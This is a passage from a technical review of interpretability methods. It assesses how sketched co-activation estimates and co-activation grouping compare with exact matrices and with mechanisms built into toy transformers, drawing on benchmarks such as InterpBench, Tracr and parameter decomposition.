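Results also depend heavily on how many true items the score covers and how long the list is. *Holo-NN* (2026) tests a method that finds nearest neighbours from compressed measurements. The method's top ten includes the single nearest item for 93.0 per cent of queries, but only 61.6 per cent of the true ten nearest. Extending the list to fifty recovers 92.0 per cent of them. The paper attributes this to a query's closest neighbours being nearly identical to one another, so the compressed data can't put them in the right order. Groups of units that fire on the same passages would cause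 the same problem. Taking a longer list than necessary and recomputing its members exactly, as Peng and colleagues did with their 32 candidates per feature, is a sensible remedy.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be computed without choosing a list length. The curve plots the share of strong pairs with estimates above a cutoff against the share of weak pairs above it, as the cutoff falls from the highest estimate to the lowest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen strong pair has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen weak one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

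AUC is misleading when strong pairs are rare. Suppose there are 500 strong pairs and 499,000 weak ones, and a method ranks 499 weak pairs first, followed immediately by all the strong pairs. A strong pair still outranks a random weak one 99.9 per cent of the time, so the AUC is 0.999. But the top 500 contains only one strong pair, which is a recall of 0.2 per cent. The method is excellent for a researcher who can recheck the top 999 pairs, which include every strong pair, but useless for one who accepts the top 500 without checking. In GPT-2 Small, 0.1 per cent of the pairs is 680,000, so rechecking that many would be a substantial job.

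Rank correlation (usually Spearman's, which is the Pearson correlation between two rankings) measures whether the whole ordering is right. If the method in this example orders everything else correctly, its rank correlation differs from 1 by about one part in 80 million. A method that puts the 500 strong pairs in perfect order at the top and shuffles the rest scores about 0.003, because nearly all of the score depends on the order of pairs that nobody is looking for.

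Matrix-norm error measures how far off the values are. The most common norm, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing the norm of the errors by the norm of the exact matrix gives a relative error. Suppose the 500 strong pairs have correlations of 0.8 and the others are typically around 0.02 in size. A method with a random error of 0.03 on every entry then has a relative error of 93 per cent off the diagonal, but it still finds every strong pair. The norm matters when the whole matrix will be used in a further calculation. For example, *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (2025) bounds the error in activation matrices reconstructed from sketches because it uses them to compute gradients during training. Such a bound does little to show which co-active pairs a sketch would find.

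If the end product is a set of groups, the natural score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs of units on which two groupings agree, either by putting both units together or by keeping them apart. Two random groupings can agree on many pairs, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, in the formula that *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025) gives:

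ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI).

Suppose the exact matrix divides six units into ABC and DEF, while the estimate divides them into AB and CDEF. The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the RI is 0.67. Random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average, an RI of 0.51, so the ARI is only 0.32. Misplacing one unit lowers the score this much because the groups are so small.

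Clustering can also lose information in the pair scores. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner reports a similarity measure that separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.87, but the clusters built from it had an ARI of only 0.21.

### ASCS against exact matrices

The most informative published test of a sketch on pairwise correlations is the evaluation of Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS), the method that drops weak pairs as it goes. Dai and colleagues used five public machine-learning datasets, including small photographs (cifar10) and news articles (rcv1), but no neural activations. They picked 1,000 features at random from each dataset, which gives the 499,500 pairs in the example above, and computed the exact matrix. The sketch had five tables of 20,000 buckets each, with about 25 pairs in each bucket. It stored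 100,000 numbers, about a fifth as many as the matrix.

They cut the datasets down so that they could compute and store the exact matrices, but they cut more than they needed to. The largest dataset, sector, has 55,197 features, and its full table of 1.5 billion entries would take about 6 gigabytes. A test at that size would have been harder to pass, because a larger table has more unrelated pairs whose estimates might be high by chance.

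For each dataset, they counted a fixed share of the pairs as signals: 10 per cent for cifar10 and epsilon, 2 per cent for gisette, and 0.5 per cent for rcv1 and sector. They acknowledge that this choice is subjective. Their main score is the average exact correlation of the pairs a method ranks highest. They compared ASCS with a plain count sketch and with Augmented Sketch, an earlier method that keeps the largest items in a separate store so they don't collide with others.

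The first column of the table below gives the length of the reported list as a share of the number of signals. Each of the other cells gives the mean exact correlation for the plain sketch, Augmented Sketch and ASCS, in that order.

| List length | cifar10 | epsilon | gisette | rcv1 | sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.88 / 0.94 |
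| 5% | 0.39 / 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.36 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
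| 100% | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.15 |

ASCS is clearly best on cifar10 and epsilon at every length. On rcv1 and sector it leads on short lists, and then the three methods converge. The short lists contain few pairs, since 1 per cent of the signals is only 25 pairs in those two datasets. On gisette, Augmented Sketch is best at every length, and at 25 per cent the gap is large (0.47 against 0.36). Dai and colleagues describe ASCS as more accurate than Augmented Sketch or comparable to it, which is fair for four of the five datasets.

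A mean correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the highest value a list of that length could reach. The exact matrix supplies this maximum, but the published comparison doesn't include it, so the scores can't be converted into recall. For gisette, other results give a rough idea of the maximum. At the 10 per cent length, ASCS levelled off at 0.63 when its sketch had 500,000 numbers, as many as the exact table. That is probably close to the maximum, so the 0.59 in the table above is a good result. At full length, Augmented Sketch scored 0.23, so the maximum is at least 0.23 and ASCS reached at most 70 per cent of it.

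In the same experiment, the method deteriorated quickly with less memory. With six tables, the mean correlation at the 10 per cent length was 0.62 for a sketch of 100,000 numbers, 0.46 for 50,000, 0.26 for 20,000 and 0.12 for 10,000. The main test therefore used a sketch just large enough to avoid a steep decline. Results changed little between four and ten tables, but with only two, the mean correlation at 100,000 numbers fell to 0.43.

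Dai and colleagues also calculated F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ASCS beat the plain sketch on all five datasets. It did so for a wide range of guesses about signal strength, which matters because users have to supply that guess before the run. On gisette, the advantage nearly vanished with 100,000 buckets per table, since collisions then did little harm even to the plain sketch. With 1,000 buckets per table, both methods failed. The published F1 scores are the maximum that each method achieved. If that means the score at the best cutoff on the estimates, someone without the exact matrix would do worse, because they wouldn't know where to put the cutoff.

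### Do the theoretical guarantees hold?

Dai and colleagues separately checked the bounds on the risk that ASCS will drop a strong pair. They used two datasets, each with 1,000 features and 2,000 samples. One was simulated, with correlations between 0.5 and 1 for 0.5 per cent of pairs and zero for the rest. The other consisted of samples drawn with replacement from gisette.

| Stage | Data | Permitted risk | Observed misses |
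|---|---|---|---|
| First test, after exploration | Simulated | 5% to 10% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| First test, after exploration | gisette | 5% to 10% | 1.4% to 3.4% |
| All later tests | Simulated | 5% to 15% | 4.2% to 7.2% |
| All later tests | gisette | 10% to 20% | 2.0% to 4.2% |

The observed rate was below the bound at every setting tested. In the first test, the bound was three to nine times the observed rate. It was much tighter in the later tests on simulated data, where the observed rate was 4.2 per cent and the bound was 5 per cent.

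This is good evidence for the mathematics, but both datasets have independent samples, and independence is the assumption that text is most likely to violate. The simulated samples are generated independently and the gisette samples are drawn at random with replacement, whereas consecutive tokens from a document depend on each other. The bounds also cover only whether a strong pair passes the tests. A pair that passes all of them can still miss the final list if enough unrelated pairs have higher estimates.

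### When the exact matrix is out of reach

Dai and colleagues also ran the method on two datasets whose correlation matrices are far too large to store, since it was designed for such cases. The URL dataset, which contains web addresses, has a 20-terabyte correlation matrix. The DNA dataset records which short strings of genetic letters occur in each sample. Its 17 million features form 144 trillion distinct pairs, which would take half a petabyte to store. Without the exact matrix, they could not compute F1, so they reported the mean correlation of the top 1,000 pairs.

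| Dataset | Sketch memory | Plain count sketch | ASCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 20 MB | 0.439 | 0.979 |
| URL | 100 MB | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| URL | 200 MB | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| DNA | 200 MB | 0.023 | 0.087 |
| DNA | 2 GB | 0.347 | 0.998 |
| DNA | 20 GB | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With 2 gigabytes of memory, ASCS reported a thousand DNA pairs that are almost perfectly correlated, but with 200 megabytes, the thousand pairs it reported are practically unrelated. On the URL dataset, also with 200 megabytes, the plain sketch did slightly better than ASCS.

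The mean of the reported correlations is a good test for false discoveries. It revealed the failure at 200 megabytes, and checking a thousand pairs takes very little computation. But it covers only the reported pairs, so it doesn't measure how many ASCS missed. The mean would be 0.998 whether the DNA data contain exactly 1,000 pairs with correlations near 1, in which case ASCS found nearly all of them, or a million, in which case it found 0.1 per cent. Estimating the misses would have required exact correlations for a random sample of features, which is feasible even at this size.

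For 13 million samples and five tables, the noise formula for plain count sketches gives a standard error of about 0.59 at 200 megabytes, 0.19 at 2 gigabytes and 0.06 at 20 gigabytes. Among 144 trillion unrelated pairs, about a thousand would have estimates more than 6.8 standard errors above zero, or above 4.0, 1.3 and 0.4 at the three sizes. No true correlation exceeds 1, so only the largest sketch separates strongly correlated pairs from the noise. The plain sketch's DNA results show the same pattern.

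On URL, however, the same calculation predicts that the plain sketch should fail at 100 megabytes, but it scored 0.980, possibly because URL has very many near-perfect pairs. Collisions raise some estimates and lower others, so with enough strong pairs, the thousand whose estimates were raised most would still rank highest. The sketch would then look accurate while missing nearly all the other strong pairs, though only an exact reference could confirm this.

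These runs were fast, taking 18 to 25 minutes for URL and 12 to 15 hours for DNA on one graphics processor, but their speed depends on sparsity. A DNA sample has 378 nonzero features on average, which form about 71,000 pairs. A single token in GPT-2 Small has almost ten thousand times as many neuron pairs to process.

### What exists for transformers

No published study appears to have compared a sketched or hashed co-activation estimate with the exact matrix on a transformer. The closest work compared two sample sizes. Balcells and colleagues computed correlations between SAE features in GPT-2 Small on 10 million tokens and again on 100 million. The mean absolute difference between corresponding entries was 0.00019.

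Their two tables differed by only 0.00019 on average, but two adjacent layers have about 604 million feature pairs. If the average covers all of them, 230,000 pairs, or about nine for every feature in a layer, could each be wrong by 0.5, although there is no reason to think the errors are so concentrated. Balcells and colleagues set all scores below 0.1 to zero, and they counted a feature as passing unchanged into the next layer if its correlation with a feature there was at least 0.95. The precision and recall of the smaller sample at those two cutoffs would have been more informative, and they could have calculated both from their two tables.

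Exact pairwise results also exist for other models. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) computed the phi coefficient for all 209 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 Large, on 35 million tokens, to test whether a new training method makes features more independent. The method lowered the average size of phi by 7.5 per cent. A similar scan of Gemma 2 9B covered 65,536 features but only 5 million tokens. The differences were small and inconsistent, and Levinson describes the scan as underpowered.

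If every feature fired equally often, two unrelated features would coincide about 340 times in the GPT-2 Large scan and about 12 times in the Gemma scan. Sampling noise inflates any average of absolute values, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. For unrelated features, noise alone would give phi an average absolute value of about 0.00013 on 35 million tokens and 0.00036 on 5 million. Levinson measured an improvement of 0.00017 on GPT-2 Large. These averages are therefore comparable only between runs on the same number of tokens.

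Subsampling has done well on the easier problem of finding the most active single units. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) looks for the most heavily used experts in three mixture-of-experts models. Over 50 trials, random samples of 10 per cent of the data gave lists with an average Jaccard similarity of at least 0.90 on nine of ten datasets; the tenth had only 374 examples. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.90 share about 95 per cent of their members. Pairs take far more data. Two unrelated units that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens fire together on 0.01 per cent, so estimating how often they do so takes about a hundred times as many tokens as estimating how often one of them fires, for the same relative precision.

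*Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) comes closer to co-activation, because it divides a trained image model into experts according to which parts are active together. With few tokens, the number and size of the experts depended strongly on the sample. With about 100,000 tokens or more (roughly 500 images), the results varied much less. This check is worth doing, but stable results can still be inaccurate, since a method that always misses the same pairs would pass it.

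### A test on GPT-2 Small

The missing comparison would take little compute, because the exact table for GPT-2 Small's neurons needs only about twenty minutes of arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues have already worked out most of the procedure. They split the text into 512-token contexts and excluded padding, newline and beginning-of-sequence tokens, which can produce extreme activations in many units at once and so create strong correlations of little interest. A tester could also use their five separately trained versions of GPT-2 Small to check whether a result depends on one particular model.

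The test should use the same text, excluded tokens, measure and numerical precision for the exact computation and for every sketching, hashing or grouping method, so that any difference is approximation error. A second exact table, computed from different documents, would show the sampling error. If the two exact tables share only 90 per cent of their top 10,000 pairs, a sketch with 95 per cent recall already adds less error than sampling does, and there is little reason to make it more accurate.

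| What to vary | Settings | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 10,000 to 100 million, in steps of ten | How much of the total error is due to sampling |
| Size of the sketch | 0.1 to 50 per cent of the number of pairs | Where accuracy collapses |
| Random hash functions | At least ten sets for each size | Whether a good result was luck |
| Order of the tokens | By document, then shuffled | Whether ASCS depends on random order |
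| Type of unit | Neurons, then SAE features | The effect of sparsity |
| Model | Five training runs | Whether the result is specific to one network |

Testing a range of sketch sizes is especially important given the DNA results, where a test at 2 gigabytes alone would not have revealed the failure at 200 megabytes.

Running a sketch token by token on neurons would be slow, but a plain count sketch can be computed from the finished exact table instead. The sketch only adds signed numbers, so hashing the table gives the same bucket totals as hashing every token's products, apart from rounding. A tester could compute the exact table once and then try hundreds of sketch sizes and hash functions on it. The same applies to Pagh's compressed multiplication, which fills its buckets faster. This shortcut doesn't work for ASCS, which uses its estimates so far to decide which pairs to add. A practical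 version of ASCS could compute exact products for batches of, say, 10,000 tokens and make that decision once per batch.

The main score should be recall of the top 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs in the exact matrix. For each cutoff, the tester should measure recall in two lists from the approximate method, one as long as the cutoff and one five times as long. The longer list would show whether recomputing its pairs exactly could correct the ranking. Results should be reported separately for positive and negative correlations, for pairs within a layer and across layers, and for rarely and frequently active units, since high overall recall could hide a complete failure on rarely active units. If clustering is the goal, the tester can cluster both matrices with the same algorithm and settings and compare the clusterings using the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

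Two comparisons would make the scores easier to interpret. The first is with plain token sampling that uses the same amount of computation, which any more complicated method should outperform. For correlations above 0.3, it may be hard to use less arithmetic than sampling does, and then lower memory use would be the only reason to choose sketching. The second is with a control dataset that has no real relationships between neurons. It can be made by taking documents of equal length and shifting each neuron's activations by a different whole number of documents. This keeps each neuron's pattern of activity within a document but breaks its connection with the other neurons. Any strong pair that a method reports on the shifted data is then a false discovery, unless both neurons follow position within the text, for example by always firing near the start.

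The plain count sketch's accuracy depends mostly on the typical size of the weak correlations, which can be measured directly from the exact matrix. With five tables of ten million buckets and 100 million independent tokens, recall should be nearly perfect if all unrelated pairs have a true correlation of zero. If background correlations are around 0.02 instead, the median of the five tables would typically be off by about 0.09, and roughly 10,000 weak pairs would have estimates above 0.38.

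## Does co-activation recover mechanisms that were built into a model?

To test whether units that are active together also work together, researchers need a model whose mechanisms are known, but nobody knows the mechanisms of an ordinary trained model for certain. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into parts five times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions that the parts read from and write to across runs and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions and no single correct one. Researchers who want a definite answer to test against therefore build the mechanism into the model themselves.

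### Compiled circuits and trained ones

Tracr, a tool released in 2023, compiles programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer, which then carries out the program exactly. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. For example, the X-Proportion model outputs, at each position, the share of the characters so far that are an "x". Tracr doesn't train the model, so the role of every component is known from the start.

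Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that these compiled models are too unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. A discovery method tuned on such models might not work on others. Co-activation methods have a more specific problem, because a unit that always outputs zero has no variance. Its correlation with other units is undefined, so a researcher would drop it at the outset. This removes most of the irrelevant units before the method runs, although identifying them is a large part of what the method is supposed to do.

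Their alternative, InterpBench, is a set of 86 small transformers. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them to implement circuits compiled by Tracr, and one to implement a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. The training repeats the following steps:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the compiled model on the base, but replace one component's activation with its value on the source, and record the output.
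3. Do the same to the matching component of the new transformer, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
4. Replace the activation of a component that has no counterpart in the circuit, and penalise any change in the new transformer's output.

They added the last step to an older procedure. Without it, a model that should compute 3x + 2 in one component could do part of the computation in two others and still pass every test in step 3. They trained the main models until both kinds of replacement gave the right result on all the validation data. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained model.

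The InterpBench models are very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues see success on them as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model. They also note that step 4 makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. This probably makes the benchmark easier for co-activation than a real model would be, since constant components can't produce misleading correlations.

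### One model, two correct circuits

Even a compiled model can have more than one correct circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with the compiled model X-Proportion. The attention head in the second layer uses its connection from the input only to get each token's position. Zero ablation replaces the signal on this connection with zeros, which destroys the position information and breaks the model. Resample ablation replaces the signal with the one from a different text. Token positions are the same in both texts, so nothing changes. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

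This had already distorted a published comparison. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the true circuit and tested three discovery algorithms, all of which used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score individual connections, as the third already did, and compared the results with the circuit defined by resampling. All three then recovered it perfectly on both X-Proportion and a second compiled model. Most of the algorithms' apparent weakness came from comparing them with the wrong circuit.

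Co-activation studies have to make a similar choice. Correlation can only detect what varies across the sampled tokens. A correlation computed over all tokens can pick up a unit that tracks position, but one computed over the tenth token of every text can't, because position is constant in that sample. These two ways of sampling correspond to different definitions of the circuit, and the reference has to use the same definition as the co-activation study.

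The dependence on ablation extends beyond compiled models. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the known circuits of ten InterpBench models and replaced some of each circuit's connections, from a single one up to 75 per cent, with connections outside the circuit. This gave them many candidates of the same size. They scored each candidate's faithfulness, meaning how closely its output distribution matched the full model's when they replaced every signal outside the candidate. Separately, they measured how often the candidate gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, always using resampling for this check.

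When faithfulness was also measured with resampling, it was higher for the candidate that did worse on new prompts in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. With zero ablation, the range was 8.4 to 70.2 per cent. On one model, faithfulness under zero ablation was higher for the worse circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the circuits it scored higher agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average. Zero ablation's poor results are partly to be expected, since the check used resampling and InterpBench models are trained with the same kind of replacement. Gupta and colleagues had already found that components outside their circuits affect the output under zero ablation. The errors under resampling are harder to discount, because both scores then used the same kind of ablation.

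### Splitting weights into parts

The most direct published test of co-activation against known mechanisms is William Mayner's study for Goodfire, an interpretability company. It compares ways of grouping the parts produced by parameter decomposition, which are pieces of weight matrices rather than neurons or SAE features. The study does not use Tracr or InterpBench.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

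W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an activation vector a, subcomponent c computes its inner activation, the number v_c · a, and outputs u_c multiplied by that number. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share the same neurons.

Each subcomponent also has a causal importance g for each input, between 0 and 1, which describes how far it can be ablated without changing the model's output. Measuring this directly would take too many ablations, so a small network learns to predict it. During training, the program multiplies each subcomponent by

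m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. It penalises any change in the model's output, and it also penalises high values of g. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact. One with g = 0 is scaled by a random amount, so it can keep that value only if the output doesn't depend on it.

In Mayner's study, two subcomponents "co-activate" when both are causally important for the same input. Causal importance can differ greatly from raw activation. For example, a subcomponent may have a large inner activation on an input but zero importance because the neurons it feeds are inactive. The co-activation statistic therefore contains information from ablations, unlike a correlation between neurons or SAE features. A good result for this statistic is only indirect evidence for methods that use raw activations.

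Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism can span several, so someone has to group them. The clustering procedure of Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) counts the tokens on which two groups are both important, and merges groups when this shortens a description of which groups the model uses on each token. For two single subcomponents that are important equally often, merging shortens the description if

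α < co/(1 − co) × log₂(k)/2,

where co is the share of one's important tokens on which the other is important too, k is the number of groups, and α is a setting chosen by the user. With 1,000 groups and α = 1, they merge if co is above about 17 per cent. With α = 10, it has to be above 67 per cent. The same co-activation counts can therefore produce quite different "mechanisms". In practice, the researchers rarely clustered at all, because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

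### Twenty checkpoints with known mechanisms

Mayner kept the published decompositions fixed and changed only the affinity, the measure of similarity used for grouping. The test covered 20 checkpoints (saved models with their decompositions) of a toy network. Fifteen used SPD, five each for networks of one, two and three layers. The other five were two-layer networks and used SPD's successor, VPD, which trains against ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

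The toy network receives about 100 input features, only a few of which are present at a time, and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature xᵢ. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network has only about 50 neurons, so each feature's computation is spread over several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues showed that SPD splits the matrices feeding those neurons into one subcomponent per feature. In a two-layer network, feature 17, for example, has one subcomponent in each layer, and Mayner counts the two as one mechanism.

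The table gives the average results for all ten affinities. The AUC scores the pairs, and the ARI scores the groups formed from them.

| Affinity | AUC | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, continuous importance | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Co-activation, importance above 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, importance above 0.01 | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.942 | 0.248 |
| Tangent-field | 0.870 | 0.211 |
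| Conditional Fisher | 0.658 | 0.096 |
| Shuffled control | 0.501 | −0.001 |
| Fisher cosine | 0.422 | −0.012 |
| Hellinger | 0.711 | −0.014 |
| Identity-G control | 0.449 | −0.021 |

Co-activation was close to perfect, with an average ARI of 1.00 for the one- and two-layer SPD networks, 0.999 for three layers and 0.97 for VPD. Before running the test, Mayner had predicted that Fisher cosine, which uses gradients to compare how subcomponents affect the model's output, would do best, but it scored at chance level. Because Mayner had predicted that another method would win, the favourable result for co-activation is unlikely to come from a choice of analysis made after the fact.

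The task suits co-activation, though, so its success is not surprising. Both subcomponents for feature 17 are needed when that feature is present and can be ablated when it is absent, so they should be important on almost exactly the same inputs. Each mechanism handles a different feature, and features are rare enough that two are seldom present together.

The scores also depend on using the correct number of groups, which someone studying a real model would not know. When Mayner repeated the clustering with a range of other numbers, co-activation's average lead over the shuffled control fell from 0.99 to 0.47. If the control stayed near zero, co-activation's own ARI averaged about 0.47 over that range. These averages depend on which numbers Mayner tried.

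The ARI also depended on the threshold for counting a subcomponent as active. It was 0.76 when the importance had to exceed 0.01 and 0.98 when it had to exceed 0.1. The lower threshold probably includes many subcomponents that matter little to the model, and a yes-or-no count gives them the same weight as essential ones. The 2026 clustering procedure uses 0.01 by default. Mayner's 95 per cent interval for the loss relative to continuous importance runs from 0 to 0.68, so the loss varied widely between networks, and it may be smaller with a different clustering algorithm.

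### Good pair scores, bad groups

K-FAC, which combines gradients with statistics about the inputs to each matrix, separated the pairs well, with an AUC of 0.94, but its ARI was only 0.25. In a two-layer network with 100 features, the matrices feeding the neurons have 200 subcomponents, each with one true partner and 198 false ones. At an AUC of 0.94, about 6 per cent of the false partners, or roughly 12 per subcomponent, score higher than a typical true one, so an algorithm that groups each subcomponent with its closest match would usually choose wrongly. At continuous co-activation's AUC of 0.997, fewer than one false partner per subcomponent scores higher. Co-activation with a threshold of 0.1 had a very slightly higher AUC than the continuous version, but a lower ARI.

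The averages combine very different results for the two decompositions. K-FAC had an ARI of 0.80 on the VPD networks, so its overall average implies only about 0.06 on the SPD ones. This may be partly because the two groups were scored on different sets of matrices. The matrices that carry the neurons' output failed a quality check in all five VPD checkpoints, so Mayner excluded them for VPD but kept them for SPD.

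### Planted mechanisms that co-activation missed

Mayner also tested the affinities on 27 artificial decompositions with groups planted in advance, and there the ranking reversed.

| Affinity | ARI, published checkpoints | ARI, planted decompositions |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous co-activation | 0.992 | −0.002 |
| Binary co-activation | 0.761 or 0.976 | −0.001 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.361 |

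Binary co-activation had an AUC of 0.47, so subcomponents from the same group were no more likely to be important together than subcomponents from different groups. A better clustering algorithm could not have recovered the groups from these pair scores.

The two tests probably differ in what defines a mechanism. In the published checkpoints, subcomponents belong together because the same input feature makes them necessary. Members of the planted groups evidently shared no such feature, but they had somewhat similar effects on the output, since Fisher cosine recovered part of the grouping.

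A third test, in which Mayner constructed the triggers and effects directly, supports this explanation. When different mechanisms had independent triggers but the same effect on the output, binary co-activation led Fisher cosine by 0.48 in ARI. When the triggers had a correlation of 0.5, the lead shrank to 0.22. Across all combinations tested, Fisher cosine was ahead by 0.16, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.34, so neither measure was clearly better. Co-activation groups parts by when the model needs them, while Fisher cosine groups them by what they do, so which one recovers the built-in mechanisms depends on whether the person who built the model defined its mechanisms by their triggers or their effects.

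Mayner gives the planted result little weight because co-activation fell short of an AUC of 0.60, the minimum set before the main comparison for it to count as a working baseline. That rule is sensible for deciding whether Fisher cosine can beat a method that works, but it can't be used to decide whether co-activation works, because it would exclude the cases in which co-activation fails. For that second question, the planted decompositions count as 27 failures, although they are artificial and all come from one recipe.

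Either benchmark alone would have given a misleading answer, and the confidence intervals don't account for this. Mayner's intervals for the published checkpoints reflect variation among 20 saved models in four families, but all 20 perform the same task. A later comparison on a 67-million-parameter language model also favoured co-activation, though nobody knows that model's true mechanisms.

InterpBench also has less variety than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) removed 48 of the 84 models they considered because they had the same circuits as eight others. A method that happens to do well on one of those eight circuits could look good on dozens of models.

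### Mechanisms that no pair reveals

Some mechanisms cannot be detected from an exact co-activation matrix, however much data goes into it. The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR). Units A and B are each on for half the inputs, independently, and unit C is on when exactly one of them is on.

| A | B | C | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 25% |
| off | on | on | 25% |
| on | off | on | 25% |
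| on | on | off | 25% |

A and C are each on for half the inputs, and both are on for a quarter, as expected by chance. Their correlation is zero, as are those of the other two pairs. But A and B together determine C, which matches A when B is off and is the opposite of A when B is on. The correlation between A and C is therefore 1 in one half of the data and −1 in the other, and the two cancel.

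Switching to another pairwise measure doesn't help. All three pairs have a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, the same as any two unrelated units that are on half the time. An Ising model like the one Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE features would give three couplings of zero, because the fit depends only on how often each unit and each pair is on. Counting triples reveals the mechanism, because the three units are never on together, whereas independent units would be on together 12.5 per cent of the time. But GPT-2 Small's neurons form 8.3 trillion triples, about 12,000 times the number of pairs. And if C depended in the same way on three units instead of two, the triples would look independent too.

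The cancellation is exact only because A and B are on half the time. If each is on with probability p, the correlation between A and C is

(1 − 2p) √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))), where q = 2p(1 − p).

The correlation between A and C is 0.20 for p = 0.4, 0.62 for p = 0.1 and 0.70 for p = 0.01. Sparse features rarely coincide, so "exactly one of A and B is on" is nearly the same as "at least one is on". At p = 0.01, the two rules differ on only one input in 10,000, and the second rule would give a correlation of 0.71. A co-activation method would therefore easily find that A and B are each related to C, but it could hardly tell which rule C follows. XOR is more likely to hide a connection between neurons, which are often active, than between SAE features, where the connection would be visible but easy to misread.

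Ablation would expose the connection in the first example, because switching A off changes C on every input where A had been on. The tester has to record the size of each change, though, since C turns on as often as it turns off and the signed changes average to zero. Even then, ablating one unit at a time misses how A and B interact. On an input where both are on, switching off either one turns C on, but switching off both leaves it off. Tan and colleagues show mathematically that the effects of two connections entering the same component can combine in this way, so scoring each connection separately can't always describe a circuit correctly.

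### Other methods on built-in circuits

Most circuit-discovery methods use ablation or gradients, and their results on InterpBench provide a baseline. In the original evaluation by Gupta and colleagues, ACDC and EAP-IG performed best. ACDC ablates one connection at a time, while EAP-IG estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients averaged over several intermediate points. EAP, a simpler gradient method, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues point out that gradients in InterpBench models are unusually small, possibly because of the training method, so the benchmark may be unfair to some gradient methods.

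Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which takes a network of connections as its input, on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUC for telling circuit connections from the rest was 0.946. A second method, which needs no known circuits for training, reached 0.950. Both scores are high but fall short of near-perfect recovery. The median test model has 262 possible connections and the median circuit has about 18, so at an AUC of 0.946, about 13 connections from outside the circuit would rank above a typical one inside it.

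CircuitLasso is much closer to co-activation, because it uses only recorded activations. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each component's activation from the activations of all earlier components, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients form the circuit. This requires one run of the model per input and no gradients. They report that, on 16 InterpBench models, the circuits were about as accurate as those of the best intervention-based methods and took a fraction of the computation to find.

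Each coefficient controls for the other components, as the couplings in an Ising model do, so it can be zero for two components that are correlated only through a third. The order of the layers also determines the direction of each connection, which cannot be inferred from correlation alone.

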